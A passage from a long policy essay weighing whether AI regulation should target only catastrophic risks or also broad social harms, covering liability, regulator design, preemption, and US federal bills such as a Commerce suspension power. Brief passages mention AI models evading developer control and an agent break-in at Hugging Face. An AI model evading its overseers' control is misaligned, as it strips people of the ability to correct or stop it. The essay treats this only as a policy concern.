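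But existing law has large gaps. Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and that the Supreme Court has made privacy cases harder to bring by ruling that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough to sue over. American injury law also works poorly for harms that have complex causes, build up from many small losses, or leave no physical injury.

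A biased hiring tool, for example, can cause a large total loss that never reaches court. In a hypothetical case, the tool lowers the chance of getting a job by two percentage points for each of a million women, and the job would be worth an extra $20,000 to each of them. The total loss is $400 million, but the average is only $400 per applicant, and almost nobody would hire a lawyer over that amount. A class action could combine the claims, but somebody would have to discover the bias first, which is hard when rejected applicants see only their own rejections.

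A gap like this is a good reason for some law, such as a duty to audit hiring tools. The duty could fall on employers and the companies that sell them software, since a frontier developer may not know that a customer is using its model to rank applicants. But if the model itself ranks women lower, a thousand customers might each have to find and correct the same flaw, and it would be less work for the developer to correct it once. The existing-law argument is therefore strong where victims can see the harm and somebody already has a duty to prevent it, but weak where the harm is hidden and the flaw is in the model.

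### Whether early rules lock in mistakes

Ball worries most about *path dependency* in AI regulation, where early choices limit later ones. For example, future AI systems might learn on the job by reading ever longer records of what they have done, or by changing their own weights. These methods would need different rules, and nobody knows yet which rules to write. He also thinks freely available models might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, so rules that discouraged such models could make things worse. But he is open to the opposite view of these models, which is partly why he favors waiting.

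This is a good argument for modest rules, but not for narrow ones. Ball fears, among other mistakes, a law that focuses on rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, and legislators writing a narrow law could easily make that mistake. They know much more about discrimination, which the law has dealt with for decades, than about a loss of control that has never happened on a large scale. Ball's record also suggests that he cares more about how heavy the duties are than about how much they cover. SB 1047 and SB 53 were both about catastrophic risk, but he opposed the first in 2024 and supported the second in 2025, after new models that reason at length had impressed him.

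Defenders of a narrow scope can repair the argument by adding that mass death is irreversible, so a legislature can't wait for a better rule on mass death the way it can for one on fraud.

The value of waiting depends on how easily the legislature can correct its rule. Suppose fraud costs $10 billion a year, and a rule written today would prevent half of it, while a rule written in two years would prevent 80 percent.

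| Choice | Fraud prevented over ten years |
|---|---|
| Write the rule now and never change it | $50 billion |
| Wait two years and write the better rule | $64 billion |
| Write the rule now and replace it after two years | $74 billion |

Waiting to regulate is better than passing a mistaken rule that becomes permanent, but worse than passing one that is temporary. A legislature worried about lock-in can therefore give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless renewed. This won't help if companies have already rebuilt their products around the rule, or if an industry that profits from it lobbies to keep it.

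Ball makes exceptions for measures that would be useful in almost any future. He supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, and specific technical defences in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The technical defences mostly concern catastrophes, but transparency and whistleblower protection could help just as much when an employee discovers that a chatbot is harming children.

### Whether a regulator does better with one task

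An agency that handled both bias and pandemic prevention would receive bias complaints every week but might never face a pandemic. Its managers would be under pressure to move staff from pandemic prevention to bias, and nobody would notice the loss until it was too late. This is the best argument for giving catastrophic risk its own regulator.

A broad remit also attracts lobbying from professions threatened by AI. Ball fears this lobbying and thinks it has already produced laws that restrict AI mental health services. Therapists would have a strong reason to lobby a regulator that could decide whether chatbots may give therapy, but little reason to lobby one that could only test whether AI helps with biological weapons.

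However, a narrow regulator would deal with a handful of very rich companies and few other interested groups. According to CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and the government is trying to catch up. The regulator would depend on those companies for information and probably for recruits. Consumer groups, unions and other industries would also watch a broad agency. Their involvement would bring more lobbying but make it harder for the developers to dominate the agency.

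A narrow regulator would also have little experience to learn from, because catastrophes are rare. An agency that investigated thousands of ordinary failures might learn how models get around controls and which safety claims companies exaggerate. A legislature can get most of the benefit of both designs by putting a catastrophe team with a protected budget inside a larger agency.

In February 2025, the British government narrowed the task of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original plans had included testing models for biased output and other effects on society.

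But the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which a new team would study with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Both are frequent harms with individual victims, so a law limited to catastrophic risks would not cover them. The government had limited the remit to security and crime, which excluded bias because bias usually doesn't involve a criminal.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee had already placed a similar emphasis, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers. The committee listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

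It's hard to tell whether dropping bias from its remit made the institute better at testing for weapons risks, because the models it tests were changing quickly at the same time. The change took no legal protection away from anyone, since the institute isn't a regulator. It relies largely on developers' cooperation and can't order them to change a model. But the public did lose an official tester that might have looked for bias, and few others have good access to unreleased models. If a legislature narrows a regulator's remit in the same way, it should decide who will take over the work the regulator stops doing.

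### What the parties can agree on

Catastrophic risk may also be the part of AI policy where a law can pass. In April 2024, four senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from the most advanced models and left out social harms. It would have required developers to tell the government about such models and get a licence before releasing them.

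In their May 2026 op-ed, Ball and Ben Buchanan made a similar appeal, writing that there were clear steps both parties could agree on. They wanted mandatory safety audits and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, according to AI Law Wiki.

So far, this agreement has produced more proposals than laws. The senators turned their framework into a bill in December 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In 2025, however, Congress passed a law against a broad social harm. The Take It Down Act, which the House approved by 409 votes to 2, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

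Public opinion doesn't clearly favour starting with catastrophe either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Concern about a message isn't the same as support for a bill, but the result gives a legislator who cares only about catastrophe a tactical reason to include provisions on children or jobs.

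Agreement between the parties is a good reason to pass a narrow law first, but it says nothing against a second law.

### When small harms add up to a catastrophe

All four arguments assume that catastrophes and social harms are separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Discussions of existential risk usually concern a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. She argues that existential risk could also be *accumulative*, with smaller AI harms weakening society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

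Her account has four steps. First, many AI systems cause local disruptions. The disruptions spread because the economy, politics and the military depend on each other. They then reinforce each other, for example when surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance. Finally, a system crosses a threshold beyond which it no longer recovers by itself.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, people can no longer tell which recordings are real, and criminals break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens ignore official instructions, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

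Social harms matter in this scenario because they make a shock more likely to become a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a severe shock, and 1 in 10 such shocks leads to a catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000. If distrust and unemployment cause 1 in 5 shocks to lead to catastrophe, the yearly chance doubles to 1 in 500, just as it would if shocks became twice as common. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that harms from existing AI could magnify other existential risks.

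If fraud and surveillance make a society more vulnerable to catastrophe, a legislature that cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to care about them. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of fraud weakens a society, though. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that regulators could monitor for early signs of trouble. But she leaves the critical thresholds for later research, so regulators couldn't yet use her model to decide which harms are dangerous enough to act on.

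She also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. COVID-19 is good evidence that shocks spread but poor evidence that they become irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years.

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which could fall within one of SB 53's listed pathways. A narrow law that prevented the attack would have prevented this collapse. She could reply that a society so vulnerable would eventually face another trigger, perhaps a natural pandemic or a war, which no AI law can prevent.

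Her proposals don't require a broad frontier law. She wants central oversight of advanced AI development, along with separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A country with a narrow frontier statute and good sectoral regulators could follow this plan if those regulators shared information with each other.

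### Losing influence without losing control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another slow route to catastrophe, which could occur even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies.

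If AI did most of this work more cheaply, a company that insisted on human workers would lose to its competitors, and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Wages would make up less of people's income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Elections might continue, but with AI systems writing the laws and running the police, voters would have less and less influence over lawmaking and policing. At the extreme, people might be unable to afford land and energy even while the economy grew.

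The paper argues that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because solving it in one place can move it to another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when the state needed them least.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this answer unconvincing and criticises Kasirzadeh on the same grounds. Both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. He thinks they treat technology as if it developed by its own logic, whereas people have always fought over new technologies, and those fights have changed what followed. A society in which millions were losing their jobs would have strikes, new political movements and perhaps serious conflict long before it reached the end of either scenario.

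Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. This doesn't help the case for narrow scope much, because laws against broad social harms are one of the ways societies push back, so a legislator can't reject them on the ground that society will surely respond. He also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval, which would be a reason to deal with job loss before people panic about it.

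Still, a broad frontier law of the usual kind wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment either. A developer could test its model for bias, report fraud and protect children while its customers replaced their whole workforce. The paper's remedies include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call limits of this kind mostly stopgaps, because everyone has more reason to evade them as they become more burdensome. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

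Ball shares some of this worry. He told Wiblin that AI might leave most people with little paid work beyond care, religion and sex work while a small elite collected the income. He also said he found it very troubling that nobody had described an attractive society after superintelligence. But in replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he opposed designing "a solution to a problem we aren't sure exists" and don't yet understand. One reader answered that governments should work out policies in advance, because they would otherwise write bad ones in a hurry when layoffs came. These positions are compatible if the advance work means collecting data and drafting options, not passing a tax.

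### Safeguards that serve both kinds of harm

Some precautions against catastrophe would also reduce ordinary harms. Ball's example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the maker of ChatGPT. He thinks many of the technical fixes for such cases resemble the fixes for bioweapons.

Suppose a developer builds a system that scans conversations with its model for signs that the user is planning a biological attack, scores each one, and alerts a human reviewer when the score is high. The same system could look for signs that a child is planning self-harm. Suppose the basic system costs $100 million, plus $10 million for each kind of harm it detects. If the law already required the developer to detect planned biological attacks, adding self-harm detection would cost another $10 million. That might easily be worth it, even if building a system only to detect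 self-harm wouldn't be worth $110 million.

The two uses would still differ after the alert, because reviewers might need to contact the police about a suspected attacker but a crisis counsellor about a suicidal teenager. They would also have to tolerate different numbers of false alarms for each use. A developer that only had to prevent catastrophes could leave out the search for self-harm, so a narrow law would make it cheaper to protect children but would not require it.

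This argument doesn't extend to every harm. Reading conversations one at a time would rarely reveal hiring bias, because a single rejection of a woman's application looks like any other rejection. A tester has to submit many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. This test can use the same staff and access as the red teaming that Tokson and colleagues describe, but little of the monitoring equipment.

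Ball concludes from the overlap that governments should prefer measures that are useful whichever danger turns out to matter most, such as requiring developers to publish how their models are supposed to behave and how often they do. Such a rule is hard to classify as narrow or broad, because it would reveal both a model that helps with weapons and one that flatters a depressed teenager.

### Whose harm counts

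Kaminski argues that describing a harm as a risk already involves a value judgment, although defenders of a narrow scope sometimes present it as a technical decision based on the numbers. She usually uses *risk regulation* to mean measuring possible harms and trying to reduce them, while largely accepting that people will use the technology. Regulators who take this approach tend to fix a product rather than ask whether anyone should use it.

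Risk analysis adds up costs and benefits across a whole population, so a large benefit to the majority can outweigh a severe harm to a few. Past risk analysts often took the average adult white man as their standard, and people who differed from him could end up with less protection. Harms that are easy to count, such as the deaths and property damage that SB 53 uses for its threshold, get more weight than a loss of privacy or dignity.

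Whether 50 deaths matter more than a million unfair rejections is a question for an elected legislature, and it can't be answered with a risk model. When experts settle such questions in technical language, voters may not notice that anyone has made a political choice.

Kaminski mainly criticizes using risk regulation for everyday AI harms like bias. She accepts that it is arguably well suited to preventing wide-scale catastrophes. Her criticism therefore also counts against broadening a frontier AI law by requiring developers to assess the risk of discrimination. They would produce a report, but an applicant rejected because of bias would get nothing from it. Kaminski stresses that lawsuits and rights to contest a decision can compensate people, respect their dignity and show regulators what they have missed. She points out that the draft EU AI Act gave no rights to individuals affected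 by AI systems, which was odd for a law largely meant to protect human rights.

Her argument fits best with two separate laws, one regulating catastrophic risks in advance and another giving people enforceable rights against discrimination. A legislature that passes only the first law is still choosing whose harms to address.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from other harms?

Critics of narrow laws also fear that such laws draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. The best direct evidence comes from survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, who found no consistent sign of this among the public.

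| Experiment | Participants | Country |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 | United States |
| May 2024 | 3,000 | Half United States, half Britain |
| June 2024 | 4,800 | United States |

An online survey company supplied the participants in samples balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice. Each person in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

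Headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. That effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few odd results are to be expected.

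In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present ones. That seems right for the public, since a survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten. But a committee with ten days for hearings can give more days to one only by giving fewer to the other.

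Other researchers suspect that distraction happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap". Testing this would require counting the hearings, staff and money devoted to each kind of harm before and after a government took up catastrophic risk, and comparing the change with that in a government that hadn't.

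The British institute's new remit shows that an official body can stop covering bias and keep covering weapons, whatever the public thinks. It doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the change, since the government cited national security and crime as its reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also casts doubt on the claim that companies use extinction to change the subject, because companies publicly show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

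### Critics who think even narrow rules are misdirected

Stout objects that even narrow rules regulate the wrong thing. He divides AI into layers, from the model to its particular capabilities and the people who can access them. In his view, most of the danger comes from who can use a few sensitive capabilities, so continuous oversight of whole systems is an indirect way to prevent misuse. If policymakers treat all the layers as one thing, any risk can seem to justify controlling all of them.

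He also expects that companies, local governments and eventually individuals will need AI defences that detect and respond to attacks in real time, and he fears that a small number of licensed overseers would slow the spread of these defences. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, where a model that finds a flaw can also help to repair it, but weaker for pathogens, because defenders still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to people. His preferred rules against specific kinds of misuse would also do little to deter a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive.

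In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe from misuse, because the model usually lacks the context to tell who is asking and why. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants the reader's password. They therefore think the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in filters that catch phishing emails when they arrive.

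They call their approach *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They contrast it with trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think this would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure could hurt everyone.

Ball's biosecurity plan shows how layers of defence could work. Developers monitor how people use their models. Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and screen the sequences. If they screen only orders above 50 units, an attacker can order many 49-unit pieces and join them. Public health agencies therefore also look for unusual pathogens in the environment, and manufacturers prepare to make vaccines quickly.

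If each layer stops 95 percent of attackers and the layers fail independently, one attacker in 20 gets past the first, one in 400 past two, and one in 8,000 past all three. The layers probably don't fail independently, though. Someone skilled enough to trick a DNA company is more likely than average to get past a chatbot's safeguards too, so the real protection would be lower.

Resilience falls partly on each side of the argument about scope. Much of it involves DNA companies, hospitals, banks and software users rather than frontier developers, and it would also help against natural pandemics and ordinary criminals. But developers still have some work to do, since only they can report what they have learned about their unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and better incident reporting, so they disagree less with laws like SB 53 than with licensing.

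### Sorting seven harms

Shavell's four questions for choosing between liability and advance regulation give a more systematic way to compare the harms. If the answers for catastrophes differed from those for ordinary harms, that would support a narrow scope for regulation. The answers below are judgements about typical cases in the United States.

| Harm | Who knows more about the risk? | Could the developer pay for it all? | Would victims sue and win? | Which is cheaper to run? | Better main tool |
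|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Developers know the models; intelligence agencies know more about attackers | No | Unlikely; the source is hard to trace | Liability | Advance regulation |
| Attack on infrastructure | The same, but utilities know their own weak points | Only up to a point | Sometimes | Liability | Regulation for the largest attacks, liability for the rest |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Developers, though they understand it poorly | Not in the worst cases | Probably, if the damage is limited | Liability | Advance regulation, backed by liability |
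| Hiring discrimination | Employers and software makers | Usually | Rarely; few applicants find out | Regulation | Advance regulation of hiring tools |
| Voice-clone fraud | Voice services and banks | Usually | Rarely; criminals are hard to find | Regulation | Advance regulation of voice services and banks |
| Chatbot harm to minors | Developers, who hold the conversations | Usually | Sometimes; families already sue | Unclear | Liability, with common safety rules |
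| Job loss | Nobody | The question doesn't arise | No; automation isn't a legal wrong | Neither | Taxes, benefits and training |

**The only clear difference between catastrophes and broad social harms is whether the developer could pay for the damage.** A developer worth $800 billion could pay for a great many wrongful rejections but not for a pandemic. This supports limiting regulation to catastrophic risks, and the case is strongest for pathogens and the worst kinds of attack and loss of control.

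The harms group differently when sorted by how likely victims are to win a lawsuit. Victims of a pathogen, a biased hiring tool or a cloned voice all struggle to find out who harmed them and with what. This can be easier for victims of loss of control, because no unknown attacker stands between them and the developer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, anyone could learn whose agents had done it.

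Administrative costs favour regulation for ordinary harms, which counts against limiting regulation to catastrophic risks. Liability costs almost nothing to run until somebody is hurt, so it is cheap for events that may never happen. But when a harm affects a million people a year, one audit can replace thousands of lawsuits. Liability's low cost for rare events is still no reason to leave pandemics to the courts, because the cost of inspecting a few developers is trivial compared with that of a pandemic.

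The harms differ least on knowledge, since developers know more than the government about their models in nearly every row. CNAS notes that developers lack national security expertise, so the government has more to contribute on pathogens and cyberattacks than on chatbots. That supports a special role for intelligence agencies, but it doesn't show that developers need no other duties.

The question of who can prevent a harm most cheaply, which is not among Shavell's four, supports a narrow scope better than those four do. Employers and hiring companies choose what to automate and can test the results on their own applicants. Banks can delay a suspicious transfer, and many voice-cloning services are much smaller than any frontier developer. A frontier law would put the duty on the wrong company in most of these cases.

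Job loss doesn't belong in the test. Shavell's questions are about accidents that more care would prevent, whereas companies usually automate jobs on purpose, and their customers may gain from lower prices. Requiring the developer to be more careful wouldn't save those jobs unless it stopped the model from being useful. If a legislature wants to help the workers, it can tax the gains from automation and share them.

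Harm to minors is the hardest case for a narrow scope. Liability works better here than for most of the other harms, because the developer can pay and families have a strong reason to sue. But a lawsuit comes after a child has been hurt, and competition weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm, since a chatbot that interrupts a lonely teenager may lose that teenager to a rival. Where the frontier developer also runs the chatbot, it sees the conversations and controls the model, so no employer, bank or small software company is better placed to prevent the harm. A rule for every large chatbot company would therefore apply to many of the same companies as a catastrophic-risk law and could use much of the same monitoring.

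## Dividing powers and remaining harms between national and state law

A national law that covers only catastrophic risk doesn't address harms from chatbots, biased hiring tools or cloned voices. State legislatures can regulate these only if Congress lets them. *Preemption* occurs when national law displaces state or local law, and even a narrow statute can preempt very little or a great deal. If the statute displaces only state rules on catastrophic risk, states can still regulate the other harms. But if it displaces state AI laws in general, no AI law will cover those harms, because Congress hasn't written one and states would be barred from doing so.

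Congress can preempt state law expressly by listing what states may no longer do. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules fill a whole field or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Two Supreme Court cases about nuclear power show how a division between national and state law works when people challenge it.

### Two rulings on nuclear power

In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with them about safety but upheld the ban. States had traditionally decided whether they needed new power plants and what electricity should cost, and California justified its ban on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere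 to send its waste might have to shut down and leave its customers to bear the cost. The Court accepted this reason without examining the legislators' actual motives, but said that a ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid.

When powers are divided by subject, whether a state law is allowed can therefore depend on the reason the legislature gives, even when the effect is the same. An AI law that reserved catastrophic risk for Congress would invite similar tactics. A state that couldn't require an audit of a model's help with pathogens might require an audit of its reliability for consumers, written to involve many of the same tests. The developer would pay for two audits of one model. But the loose boundary left California with real power over nuclear plants, which it would have lost if the Court had treated everything about them as a safety question.

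The other case began in November 1974, when plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash days later. Her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, over the contamination, and a jury awarded about $10.5 million, including $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that punishing it for how it handled plutonium amounted to safety regulation.

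In *Silkwood* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that exclusive federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a $10 million penalty under state law. Congress had given people injured by radiation no federal remedy, and had assumed when it passed the Price-Anderson Act that they would sue under state law. The majority admitted that allowing such penalties fitted awkwardly with federal control of safety. The dissenters also had a point, since a penalty that large can change how a company runs a plant as surely as a rule can.

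After *Silkwood*, the federal government could write the safety rules while states made companies pay for the harm. The ruling also suggests that judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has left victims without a remedy unless it says so. That wouldn't help victims if Congress explicitly removed their remedy, as some of the AI proposals would.

### Overriding state law without replacing it

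The first attempts to preempt state AI laws included no national rules to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement under which federal law would override a state AI law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

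The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, contends that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC is probably right about the executive order itself. A president can send lawyers to court, but they must still show that the state has violated the Constitution or a federal law. The FTC has a slightly stronger case because it enforces a statute against unfair and deceptive business practices, but that statute doesn't mention AI.

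Threatening to withhold money may work better than either legal theory. A state that wants the broadband funds has a reason to weaken its law even if it would have won in court.

### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law was the main state attempt to impose duties to prevent a broad social harm before it occurs. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would also have required those businesses to assess the systems' effects.

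Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued, and so did the Justice Department. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The original duties never applied to anyone, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but Polis had doubted the law since he signed it. Colorado's experience shows that a state can lose a broad law without an act of Congress. A legislator who wants to leave regulating discrimination to the states should ask whether they can keep the laws they pass while the federal government is suing them.

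Other states have resisted pressure. Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### Five national proposals

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House recommends that Congress pass something close to the opposite of a narrow law. The proposals include national rules requiring AI services that attract minors to reduce the risk of self-harm. On catastrophic risk, the White House asks only that national security agencies learn to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. It also wants to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress followed these recommendations, it would remove much of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois without replacing them with binding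 safety duties.

The framework would also limit liability, as *Silkwood* helps show, by barring states from "penalizing" a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. If courts read "penalize" to include compensatory damages, the families of people killed by a terrorist's pathogen could recover nothing from the developer under state law, however careless the developer had been. They could still claim compensation if the word covered only fines and punitive damages.

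In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its duties for frontier developers were similar to SB 53's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered matters well outside frontier safety, such as disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI.

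For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That goes well beyond catastrophe. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office confirmed that it would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Those summaries mostly matter to people worried about copyright and privacy, and have little to do with pandemics. Her office described the state frontier laws as "federalized", since national duties would take their place, but described the training-data law simply as preempted. **A law leaves a harm without a rule when its preemption clause covers more than its duties do.**

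The two representatives introduced the frontier part as a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

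Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) have been negotiating a different bill. It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No text was public in September, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

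According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own bill. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down.

| Proposal | What it covers | Power to block a model | Who decides | State law displaced | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
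| White House framework, March | Children, creators, free speech, jobs and infrastructure; no safety duties for catastrophic risk | None | Nobody | Rules on AI development, and "undue burdens" on its use | No end date |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Catastrophic risk, with provisions on work, fraud and cybersecurity | None reported | – | Rules specifically on AI development | Three years |
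| FRONTIER Act, July | Catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Senate draft, September | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Release | The government; the company could go to court | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Catastrophic risk from the largest developers' models | Release and use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | Not reported |

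Press accounts of the House proposals often mix them up. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act for preempting state law for three years. That limit was in the June draft, but preemption in the bill introduced in July has no end date, so his objection applies to it even more strongly.

### Who could switch a model off

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four stages:

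1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too pressing.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide after receiving the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding about the risk.

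Courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a judge could consider whether the Secretary had been right. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, which an $800 billion company could afford for a long time, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

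The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is far off. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic in the next decade arguably presents a risk today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but it would be better for Congress to say how soon the harm has to be expected.

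The bill would also take power away from the rest of the government by making the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a real problem. Export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. But the limit applies only to action taken at least substantially on that ground. An administration that cited foreign policy could probably still use export controls, just as California could stop nuclear plants by citing costs.

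Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other agency could act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, which recently went through a suspension, has an obvious interest in making suspensions harder.

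Whether a judge should rule before the government suspends a model depends on how often warnings are right and how long the judge takes. As an invented example, suppose that one warning in ten is right, and that a correctly flagged model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of contributing to the disaster described earlier, which would kill 3.3 million people at a cost of about $47 trillion. Leaving a flagged model on for a week then costs $4.7 billion on average. If suspending it costs its users and developer $1 billion a week, the government should suspend it before the judge rules. Waiting is better only if fewer than about one warning in 47 is right.

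A judge who ruled within a day would reduce the average cost of waiting to about $700 million. Federal judges can issue temporary orders that quickly, though they would have to understand the evidence, some of which might be classified. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days, and longer only if a judge extended the order.

### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

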